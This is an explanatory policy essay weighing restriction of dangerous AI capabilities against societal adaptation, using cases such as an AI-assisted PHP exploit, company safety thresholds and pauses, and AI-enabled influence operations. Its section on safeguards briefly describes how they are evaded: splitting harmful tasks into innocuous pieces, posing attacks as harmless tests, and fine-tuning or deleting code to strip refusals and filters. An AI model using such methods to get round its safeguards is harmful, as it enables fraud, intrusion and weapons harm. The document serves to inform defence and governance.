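# Restricting Dangerous AI or Strengthening Society's Defences: How to Weigh the Two Against Misuse

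## How AI misuse causes harm, and where it can be stopped

An AI model that can find flaws in software is as useful to people who want to break into that software as it is to the people who maintain it. Many other AI capabilities, in biology as well as in computing, can also be used to help or to harm. Governments and AI companies therefore have to decide how far to limit access to such capabilities and how far to rely on better protection for everyone who might be attacked.

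Both uses came together in the autumn of 2026 over a flaw in PHP, an open-source programming language that runs about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. Its maintainers had known since 2024 about a weakness in how it handles memory, but they had found neither a way to exploit it nor a fix, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). On July 30 the security firm Calif began to audit the language with tools from OpenAI. By August 11 it had found a way for an outsider to run code on someone else's server without a password, under certain conditions. A person still chose where to look, as the consultant Daniel Card points out in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, but getting from a known weakness to a working attack took twelve days. The repair took two more months. PHP's maintainers led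 that work, with help from a coalition described in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, and released the fix on October 21.

Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* reports that one of the decoy servers Amazon keeps to study attackers recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before they were published. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws, or whether AI was involved. Soon after the release, the network company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *The internet is under attack, and we have very few answers*, OpenAI acknowledged that the capabilities that help people repair flaws "can also help attackers rapidly develop offensive tools and exploits".

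An intruder who uses a model in this way is misusing it. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". The harm must be intended, so an engineer whose AI-written code accidentally knocks out a hospital's booking system has not misused AI. Damage that an AI system does without anyone asking for it is not misuse either, but a separate problem with other remedies. People disagree about which outcomes are harmful, and Anderljung and Hazell admit that this makes the concept political. They keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful, a standard that covers fraud, break-ins and chemical weapons.

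### From capability to harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from training a model to someone being harmed into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its running example is spear phishing, in which an attacker writes to a particular person, posing as someone they trust, to try to get a password or a document.

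Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model that can write fluent, personal messages (development). It sells the model, and a criminal becomes a customer (diffusion). The criminal uses the model to write to the staff of an arms manufacturer (use). One message deceives an employee, and the criminal gets into the firm's confidential files (initial harm). The criminal then sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weak points, and people die as a result. Bernardi and colleagues reserve the word "impact" for this last step. Separating it from the initial harm is useful because the firm and its government can still act after a design is stolen and before anyone dies.

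Restriction acts on development and diffusion by limiting which AI capabilities exist, who can use them or what they may be used for. Adaptation acts on the remaining steps. It takes the capability and its spread as given and changes other things in society to reduce the harm that follows. Bernardi and colleagues compare the two to climate policy, where governments can both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway. A society's resilience is its capacity to adapt to, withstand and recover from harm.

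| Step | What could stop the phishing attack just before this step | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or make its text easier to identify as AI-written | Restriction |
| Diffusion | Release the model in stages; offer it only through the company's own service; close the accounts of customers who break the rules | Restriction |
| Use | Make staff names and contact details harder to find; make punishment a credible threat | Adaptation (avoidance) |
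| Initial harm | Train staff to spot false messages; flag suspect mail; require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files | Adaptation (defence) |
| Impact | Plant false documents among the real ones; give staff with the necessary know-how less reason to work for the foreign state | Adaptation (remedy) |

Some measures do not fit neatly into one category. Courts punish people after the harm, but punishment counts as avoidance because its main purpose is to deter future crimes. Controls on physical ingredients are harder to place. A model's design for a new poison is of little use to someone who cannot buy the chemicals, so Anderljung and Hazell group rules for chemical suppliers with restrictions on AI, as limits on what an attacker can do. Under Bernardi and colleagues' scheme, these rules count as adaptation because they do not change the AI or its availability. This classification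 is more useful for deciding how much to restrict AI itself.

Some early measures also become useful only later. A company that logs what its model writes, and for whom, may fail to stop a phishing campaign but still help the police find the sender.

Early intervention is less precise. A phishing message can look much like a marketing email, and the company whose model wrote it often doesn't know what the customer plans to do with it. The firm that receives the message knows who the sender claims to be and whether that person normally asks for passwords. Anderljung and Hazell conclude that later measures will usually be more precise. They make an exception for harms such as a chemical attack, where there are too many possible targets to protect and little anyone can do afterwards.

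The PHP patch was a defence measure: it made the attack fail on servers that had installed it, without taking any tool away from attackers. The episode also shows why harm should not be judged by the number of attempts. About three weeks after the patch, Card told ITPro that only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed, despite those millions of attempts. Patching does not fully explain the low count, because the attack also turned out to be harder on a live website than in a demonstration, and earlier break-ins may still be discovered.

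### Hosted models, safeguards and open weights

How much a developer can restrict a model's use depends largely on where the model runs. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and customers send requests through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send them. Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can add safeguards there.

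Developers train the model itself to refuse harmful requests, then collect the tricks that get past it and train it again on those. Filters are separate programs that check what a customer asks and what the model answers, and block what looks dangerous. Account checks focus on the customer more than the request. A company can compare names with lists of known scammers or sanctioned firms, watch for patterns across many conversations, and cut people off.

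Attackers can get past each of these. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, describe how developers have long been closing loopholes while attackers find new ones. One simple trick is to break a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and ask for each in a separate conversation. A single crowdsourced project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Safeguards have also failed outside research settings. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) relays a report that hackers largely automated attacks on 400 financial institutions in Latin America with help from models made by Anthropic, Moonshot and SpaceXSI. The hackers apparently got around some of the models' safeguards by presenting the attacks to them as a harmless test.

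Safeguards can also block legitimate requests. Someone who asks for the best way to hack a certain network may be an intruder or the person whose job is to protect it. So the harm a restriction prevents has to be weighed against the legitimate benefit it removes, a balance known as the misuse–use tradeoff. Account checks can ease this tradeoff a little. OpenAI designed its preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, mainly to reduce unnecessary refusals, and SecurityWeek reports that the company gives only verified defenders access to the full version.

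Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and open weights let people who could never afford that study one, adapt it to a neglected language, or run it on their own machines without sending private data to a company. But the developer's account checks and server-side filters do not apply to a downloaded copy. The model still has its trained refusals, but a user with some skill can remove them by training it a little further on harmful examples. Some safeguards can be removed without any training. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter that users could switch off by deleting a few lines of code.

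A more robust option is for developers to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this works ten times better against harmful retraining than defences added after training. But leaving material out can also deprive the model of useful knowledge. For example, a model that knows no virology is less helpful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

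Once a model's weights are released, the developer cannot get them back. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take the model down, which will stop many casual users, but this does not remove copies already saved on private drives or uploaded elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a safer version, whereas a company that keeps the weights on its own servers can change or withdraw the model for every customer at once. Leaks and thefts have much the same result as a deliberate release. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of outright theft, though they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

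### Four positions

Much of the argument about what to do depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning whether a given technology or investment helps attackers or defenders more. A tool that finds software flaws could help either side more, depending on who finds a flaw first and how quickly it is fixed. Theories differ on what shifts the balance, but Bengio and colleagues treat it as partly a matter of choice, because decisions about access, research funding and technical standards all affect it.

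Those who favour restriction want to keep the most dangerous capabilities from malicious users at the source. Anderljung and Hazell support this where the potential harm is great, other measures fall short and the restriction can be well targeted. Those who favour resilience expect the capabilities to spread anyway as costs fall, and would focus on preparing during the adaptation buffer, the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. A third camp would give selected defenders a new model before anyone else. Advocates of wide release would give the tools to as many people as possible, because they think most of the people who need to defend something will never be on a company's list of trusted partners.

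Few people hold only one of these views. Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation as a complement to restriction. In April 2026, Anthropic combined several of the views when it withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public but gave it to around 50 companies and organisations so that they could secure critical software. Its eventual goal was still for users to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale", as quoted in KIOS's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026).

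The two camps disagree largely over factual questions, the first of which is whom a restriction delays. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about 6 to 12 months, according to Mother Jones, so withholding a model may delay an attacker who has to wait for an open one. It does less against an attacker who can trick a hosted model, and for some tasks, capable models are already available to anyone. Otto (2026), in *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes how a reporter with no coding experience spent six hours with two free AI models and found a real flaw in a website plugin with more than 40,000 active installations.

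People also disagree about who gains more when attackers and defenders have the same model. Computer scientist Ning Zhang points out in WashU (2026) that security teams can work directly on their own systems and code, while attackers usually have to probe from outside. This advantage favours wide access, though Zhang did not propose a release policy. But Bengio and colleagues observe that a hospital or power company needs assurance that an AI tool is reliable before adopting it. A criminal can try the tool without waiting for that assurance.

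Institutions may not use the time that a restriction gains for them. PHP's maintainers had two years' notice of the underlying weakness, but they did not at first see it as a cause for concern, and they debated how to fix it without breaking other people's software. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) notes that the team consisted of one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Nearly a week after the patch was released, the scanning firm Censys still counted 32.5 million PHP services on vulnerable versions, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Some of those had probably received the fix without a change of version number, and more than 60 million other services did not reveal their version.

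## The case for restricting dangerous capabilities

The case for restriction is strongest for attacks whose damage cannot be reversed. By contrast, a website owner who installs a security patch too late can often restore the site from a backup. Anderljung and Hazell note that societies mostly deal with intentional harm by finding and punishing the people responsible, and they see good reasons to handle much AI misuse the same way. But a few capabilities could let a small group do catastrophic damage. They argue that where nobody has an adequate defence, it makes sense to reduce the number of people who can attempt the attack.

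In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000, although its members had limited expertise. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses this example to argue that a similar group with a capable AI model could do far worse, because the model could explain how to design a weapon, obtain its materials and disperse it. If the weapon were a disease, it would also spread by itself.

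Their other main example is infrastructure. An attacker who took over enough digital thermostats could switch them on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. The operators of power and water systems often cannot patch quickly, because the equipment has to keep running or the company that wrote the software has gone out of business. An attacker needs only one flaw that the operators have overlooked. Hendrycks and colleagues consider some software more resilient, such as the Chrome browser, which Google updates often.

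They draw a general rule from these examples. Technologies that favour defenders should spread widely, and those that favour attackers should be limited only if the harm could grow into a catastrophe. If the harm would stay local, they call the choice debatable. The rule is easier to apply to a single capability than to a whole model, since one model may help a browser's developers more than their attackers but help a water company less than its attackers.

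Supporters of restriction also point out that wrongly withholding a model is easier to correct than wrongly publishing its weights, because a company can release the model later but can't take back published weights. If nobody yet knows how dangerous a model is, waiting keeps both options open.

Restrictions can be useful even if they don't stop everyone. In 2021 two researchers altered MegaSyn, a program that designs drug molecules, so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it had listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, so limiting access to one such program would not stop a skilled chemist from building another. Anderljung and Hazell accept this, but think reducing the number of people who could do harm is still worthwhile.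 Many would-be attackers are not skilled chemists, and those who are would still have to make the substance and disperse it.

### Three levers borrowed from arms control

Hendrycks and colleagues favour nonproliferation, a strategy of indefinitely keeping dangerous capabilities from malicious actors, by which they mean terrorists and small pariah states. Governments have long tried to keep nuclear and chemical weapons from such groups by controlling enriched uranium and plutonium (the fissile material in a bomb) and the precursor chemicals for poison gas. Countries license exports, measure quantities before and after shipment, and warn one another about suspicious buyers. Hendrycks and colleagues credit these controls with helping to make catastrophes rare, and they propose three ways to do something similar with AI.

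Compute security, the restriction most like uranium control, means knowing where the most advanced AI chips are and keeping them from smugglers. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so governments can count them. A seller would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, and the buyer would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would show whether the chips stayed there between visits. A chip can also work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known places, and this is usually enough to tell which country it is in. It could then shut itself down if someone had moved it without permission. Hendrycks and colleagues want to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers can deliver, but do not expect perfect enforcement.

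The comparison with uranium works fairly well for training a leading model, which takes many chips. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to train models and their scores on standard tests. The comparison works less well for specialised programs such as MegaSyn, which ran on an old laptop. Also, a bomb uses up its uranium, but anyone who has a trained model can copy it and run the copy on far fewer chips than training took. Chip controls could therefore stop a terrorist group from training its own leading model, but not from using a leaked one.

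Information security is meant to prevent those leaks by protecting the weights and the research ideas behind them, much as governments keep weapon designs secret. A company would give access to the weights only to staff who need it, vet those staff, and add several layers of protection in case one fails. Hendrycks and colleagues want security strong enough to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who might publish the weights out of conviction. They would not try to stop the most capable governments, because that could take years and would drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies.

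They make this choice because they consider a terrorist group far more likely than a rival superpower to build a biological weapon. They therefore regard public release of a dangerous model as potentially much worse than theft by a foreign state, and propose an international agreement not to release the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. They expect rivals to see a common interest in such limits, as the United States and Russia did after the Soviet collapse, when an American programme helped to secure Russia's loose uranium and chemical weapons.

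The remaining measure, called AI security, is to put safeguards on the models that the public can use. The precedent is companies that make DNA to order and check whether a customer has asked for part of a known pathogen. An AI company can likewise combine trained refusals, filters, account checks and "circuit breakers", which interrupt the model when its internal activity suggests it is working on a weapon. A virologist with a legitimate need could get fuller access after an identity check. Governments would test the safeguards, partly because much of the relevant weapons knowledge is classified. A company would be presumed partly liable if someone used its model to cause mass harm.

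Using several safeguards together can stop more misuse than using one, because an attacker has to get past all of them. If three filters each missed one dangerous request in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one request in a thousand would get through. In practice the mistakes are often related. For example, an attacker who splits a task into harmless-looking pieces may get past all three filters. More layers still help, but multiplying their failure rates can make them look much safer than they are.

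All three levers also give governments and companies more control over what people may build, publish and ask, which reduces liberty as well as convenience.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

Anderljung and Hazell give three conditions that strengthen the case for restricting a capability. One is that later measures do not work well enough. Their example is nuclear weapons. Missile defences are unreliable and can provoke rivals, and retaliation risks a wider war, so governments try to limit who has the weapons.

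Another condition is that the harm is large, either relative to the tool's benefits or in absolute terms. DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, did more harm than good overall, and Anderljung and Hazell would prefer that such tools did not exist. The benefits of drug-discovery software may well exceed its harms, but the possible harm is so severe that it is worth spending a lot to find a precise way of preventing it.

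The third condition is that the restriction has little effect on legitimate use. For example, a company could offer its drug-discovery model only through its own servers, block molecules above a certain toxicity, and let approved researchers work on antidotes. Most chemists would hardly notice these limits, and logging requests affects ordinary users even less.

A formula connects the last two conditions. It expresses the misuse–use tradeoff as the product of two ratios:

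Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

The Value Ratio compares the total harm with the total benefit before anyone intervenes. The Targetedness Ratio measures how much harder the restriction falls on misuse than on use. A product above 1 means that the restriction prevents more harm than the benefit it removes. (Anderljung and Hazell's prose defines targetedness the other way up, but only the version in their equation gives this result.)

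In an invented example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests to a model are misuses, and each misuse does 200 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The Value Ratio is about 0.2, so the model does roughly five times more good than harm. A filter stops 90% of the misuses and 2% of the legitimate uses, so its Targetedness Ratio is 45. The product of the two ratios is about 9.

That calculation assumes that people stopped by the filter give up. Some will find a substitute that gives them an equivalent capability, such as a rival's model or a stolen copy. If nine in ten of the blocked misusers succeed this way, the filter prevents only a tenth as much harm, and the product falls to about 0.9. The filter now does slightly more harm than good, even though its accuracy is unchanged. The table shows these cases and two others, counting the value of one legitimate use as 1.

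| Invented case | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter works and nobody finds a substitute | 180,000 | 19,980 | about 9 |
| Nine in ten blocked misusers find a substitute | 18,000 | 19,980 | about 0.9 |
| As above, and half of the blocked legitimate users find one too | 18,000 | 9,990 | about 1.8 |
| The company closes the model to everyone, and nobody finds a substitute | 200,000 | 999,000 | about 0.2 |

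Substitutes can make a restriction less harmful to legitimate users as well as less effective against attackers. A security engineer refused by one company may be able to use another company's model, so it matters whether attackers or legitimate users can switch more easily. The last case shows why a total ban needs a different justification from a filter. A ban affects everyone equally, so it passes the test only if the capability does more harm than good overall, as Anderljung and Hazell believe DeepNude does.

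The averages can also hide the possibility of a single catastrophic misuse, which worries supporters of restriction most. Suppose one of the 1,000 misuses would do as much harm as a million legitimate uses do good. Even if nine in ten blocked misusers find a substitute, the expected product rises from 0.9 to about 5.4, provided that the worst attacker is as likely to be stopped as the others. But the worst attacker may also be the most determined. If that person is certain to find another route, the product is back at about 0.9. So to justify a restriction by the prospect of a catastrophe, supporters also need some reason to think it would stop the people capable of causing one.

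Real figures for such calculations are scarce, and Anderljung and Hazell call for research to produce them. One of the few they give comes from an early OpenAI tool for recognising AI-written text. It caught 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, so its targetedness was about 3, compared with 45 in the invented example. Anderljung and Hazell doubt that this was precise enough for use against phishing. The formula also leaves out the cost of building and running a restriction, which must be subtracted from whatever the restriction saves.

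### Company thresholds and Anthropic's pause

AI companies do not publish calculations of this kind before each release. Their safety policies rely on capability thresholds. If a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, the company must add stronger safeguards before going further. Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on such "if-then" commitments in September 2023. For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would require stricter protection against misuse and theft of its weights.

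Anthropic has revised the policy several times and lists version 3.3 as taking effect in May 2026. Some of the policy's commitments apply whatever other companies do. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, version 3.0 commits Anthropic to filters, access controls and security controls once a model reaches its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Such a commitment matters most when a competitor lacks these safeguards, which is also when attackers are most likely to have another model to use instead.

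OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, defines two levels of capability. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open up unprecedented ones. The April 2025 version forbids OpenAI to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. OpenAI must have safeguards in place while developing a Critical model, even if it never plans to release the model. This requirement makes sense if thieves or insiders might get hold of an unreleased model.

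OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High for cybersecurity. In August 2026, after new tests, it announced that it could not rule out capabilities at the higher level, Critical, in a new model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named the model as Astra, then in development, and described the evidence as preliminary. The company said it was strengthening its safeguards at every stage of training. Acting before the evidence is conclusive fits the argument for caution, because by the time a company has proof of a catastrophic capability, someone else may have used it. But it also makes the threshold a matter of judgement. An internal group of OpenAI's leaders advises on which safeguards are enough.

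Anthropic went further in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that the danger of misuse depends on the safeguards developers choose and how they test them. He disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, or filters. The classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", he wrote, in a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The pause delayed some launches.

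Some news coverage confused this pause with another decision in the same essay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the two. The release pause applies to models Anthropic has already developed and has no fixed end date. In the other decision, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. It moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

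The second decision partly illustrates the information-security lever. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur describes new, highly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models, which should make the weights harder to steal. Anthropic also reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reported on December 3 that the company's existing models remained available. The company had not announced an end to the release pause by then.

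For now, Anthropic decides for itself when its filters are good enough. Waiting also puts it at a disadvantage, since its competitors are free to release their own models. Amodei wants the law to change this. The essay proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations that they license, and Mathur reports that regulators would be able to block a release if they found the risk unacceptable. Such a law would also reduce the number of substitute models, at least from the companies it covers.

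### Whether a delay is enough

Critics say restrictions cannot last, because rivals catch up and weights leak. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that controls on weapons materials are also imperfect but have still been worth having. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) has a more modest aim, calling for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. On this view, a restriction can succeed even if it eventually ends, as long as people use the time well.

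The delays so far have lasted weeks or months. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic held its Mythos model back for four months. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei calls even six weeks "substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and Chinese models tend to trail theirs by six to 12 months. With such short leads, a company that waits risks losing much of its advantage. Short leads also limit how long a company acting alone can keep a capability from attackers, although how quickly a particular capability spreads can be measured separately.

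Delaying access to a dangerous capability can prevent harm even if nobody uses the time to prepare. A fraudster who gets a tool four months later has four fewer months to use it. But the same delay may only postpone a single catastrophic attack, unless the police find the group planning it or someone builds a defence first. Delay can also cause harm. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, slowing the models that do the research could lead to more deaths, which is a reason to restrict particular capabilities and keep the rest available.

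The case for delay is therefore easiest to make for software, where people can use the time to find and fix flaws. It is harder to make for attacks that have no adequate defence, even though restriction seems most necessary against them. If four months will not produce a defence, supporters have to make the restriction last or use the time to put another barrier in place. For chemical weapons, Anderljung and Hazell think that barriers outside AI probably matter even more than limits on the models. Companies that make chemicals to order could screen those orders, and governments could control the equipment needed to produce a toxin. Those checks would still work after everyone had access to the design software.

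## The case for making society harder to harm

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner would like much more of society's protection to work like the screening of chemical orders, which does not depend on keeping AI models away from anyone. She shares most of the worry behind the arms-control approach of Hendrycks and colleagues. She agrees that AI could make it much easier to attack a power grid or build a biological weapon, that some people will try, and that society is not ready to stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must keep the capability from such people indefinitely. She expects that policy to fail, and to greatly restrict freedom in the process.

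### Why a permanent limit reaches more and more people

The best AI models cost more to train each year, but once someone has reached a given level of ability, matching it gets cheaper because chips improve and researchers find more efficient training methods. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. The computing power to train it cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. If the cost kept falling at that rate, a similar model would cost less than $5,000 six years after the original.

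Toner therefore distinguishes between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers the most advanced systems at any given time, so a rule about the ten largest training runs would always apply to about ten projects. A fixed-capability target covers a set level of ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox in a garage. The number of people who can reach a fixed level keeps growing. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that, by 2024, 29 organisations had used more computing power to train a model than GPT-3 required, not counting anyone who matched GPT-3 with less.

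Preventing terrorism means keeping a fixed level of capability from terrorists. Someone who needs a certain amount of help to make a virus is just as dangerous after better models appear. Toner compares the problem to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

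The distinction also affects what chip controls can achieve. Toner considers them useless for stopping someone from running eight AI chips in a basement, but a more realistic way to limit how many groups can build a cluster of several hundred thousand.

Some people reply that the frontier matters for misuse too, since defenders with the newest model could protect everyone from attackers with older ones. Toner thinks this will work in some cases. But even if a new model designs a vaccine against a virus made with an older one, someone still has to manufacture and distribute the vaccine.

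### The adaptation buffer

Toner would treat the adaptation buffer, the period before a dangerous capability spreads widely, as a limited time to prepare. In her account, it begins as soon as people can clearly forecast the capability, which may be before any model has demonstrated it. During this period, governments could help power and water companies rework their security, and software firms could build the newest models' abilities into widely used defensive products. For biology, she suggests stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease more closely and developing drugs that work against many viruses. Toner is not a specialist in cybersecurity or biology and offers these only as examples, many of which do not involve AI.

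Toner proposes two ways to gain more time. One is a short, targeted restriction, such as keeping a new model private for some months before anyone releases an open-weight equivalent. The other is better forecasting, so that people can start preparing before the first demonstration. In an uplift trial, testers compare how well people do a task with and without a model. If the gap widens with each new model, a dangerous capability may be close. OpenAI reported that its Deep Research system was nearly able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

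In a hypothetical example, a model first demonstrates the ability to break into water systems in January, and an open-weight model can do the same by September. That gives water companies eight months, but they need 14 to replace their oldest equipment. They would have just enough time if testers predicted the capability four months ahead and developers delayed the open release by two months, but not if only one of these happened.

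Forecasting doesn't restrict legitimate users, so it avoids the misuse–use tradeoff that comes with a delay. But forecasts can be wrong, and a water company that spends heavily on a threat that never arrives may ignore the next warning. Toner's biological measures carry less of this risk, because protective equipment and disease monitoring also help in natural outbreaks.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

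Bernardi and colleagues apply three kinds of adaptation to phishing, each at a different stage. Avoidance reduces the harmful use of an AI capability that already exists. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed when someone does try to cause harm. Remedy limits the damage from attempts that succeed.

For an attack on a power grid, avoidance could include agreements between countries to track and prosecute attackers. The grid's operator could defend it by using AI to find and fix flaws in its software. Remedies would include backup generators in hospitals and engineers who have practised restarting the grid.

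The effects of avoidance, defence and remedy multiply. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts, one in ten succeeds, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The total harm is $100 million. If avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the damage, the total falls to $12.5 million. But if a new AI model then lets the criminals make ten times as many attempts, the total rises to $125 million, more than the original $100 million. Adaptation therefore has to keep improving as attackers do.

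### Influence operations

An influence operation is an attempt to sway public opinion or politics by people who hide their identity or intentions. It is hard to prevent by restricting an AI model, because a propagandist's requests often look the same as anyone else's. A propagandist might ask for help with an article about Iran, as many honest writers do.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two such campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms* reports that they asked the model to check a draft against a publication's submission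 rules, suggest edits and write an email to the editor. A filter would have little basis for blocking these requests, since the main deception was the author's identity. One article reached an American newspaper, the Port St. Joe Star, through an organisation that had supplied the paper for years. The publisher trusted that organisation and did not check the writer's identity.

The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They hired local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that these employees seem to have written much of the centre's material themselves. Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would therefore have missed that material.

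The campaign's widest-reaching trick also relied on impersonation. The operators said they posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one such event. WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Polish news story about the event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning entry for people who professed support for Bandera.

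Researchers rate the reach of such campaigns on the six-level Breakout Scale. At level 1, a message stays within one community or platform, and at level 6 it leads to a policy change, violence or some other concrete action. None of the five operations that OpenAI reported in 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described a campaign that promoted a supposed expert institute. OpenAI put it at the low end of level 3, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. The Russian campaign in October reached level 5, the highest OpenAI had recorded.

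The scale measures how far a message travels, so these ratings do not show that AI has made propaganda more persuasive. People may repeat a message only to deny it. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that both groups' methods largely resembled those used before generative AI. OpenAI rated the Iranian group's articles at level 4 but its social media comments, which are easier to mass-produce, at only level 2. The operators' own claims are also unreliable. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the Russians asked the model to find events they could falsely take credit for.

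OpenAI's control of the model helped expose the operations. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and the disinformation researcher Darren Linvill told WXXI News that this helped get them caught. OpenAI could not have seen those reports if the operators had run an open-weight model on their own computers. But the Iranian articles had been appearing for 15 months by the time OpenAI announced the bans, so other people's defences still mattered.

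Several of those defences were ordinary checks. For example, an editor could have looked up one supposed American journalist's Instagram account and seen from its public information that it was based in Iran. After the exposure, some outlets removed articles, and the organisation that had supplied the Port St. Joe Star tightened its AI policy. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian summary of reporting by NBC News, describes a fake recording that the Russian group spread during protests in Bolivia, in which a water company official said the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. The government countered this by issuing a denial.

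It is less clear how well such measures work in general. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024) reviewed the evidence on ten countermeasures. They fit Bernardi and colleagues' categories fairly well, though the report did not use those categories. The table shows five of the ten, treating a reader's false belief as the initial harm.

| Measure | Kind of adaptation | Evidence |
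|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and indictments | Avoidance | Little sign that they deter foreign campaigns overall, though some individuals and hired firms may respond |
| Removing networks of fake accounts | Avoidance | May reduce their influence if platforms keep doing it, but the data are fragmentary |
| Teaching media literacy | Defence | Helps people recognise false stories, but takes years and costs a lot to reach many of them |
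| Labelling false posts | Defence | Large, assertive labels reduce belief and sharing; cautious, generic ones often do not |
| Fact-checking | Defence or remedy | Corrects beliefs about specific claims, often without changing people's political attitudes |

The review found no measure that was well studied, very effective and easy to scale, and recommended using several while continuing to test them. Some can also have side effects. For example, labels can make readers trust unlabelled posts too much. Bernardi and colleagues warn of a "liar's dividend", where a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake because people know how easy fakes are to make.

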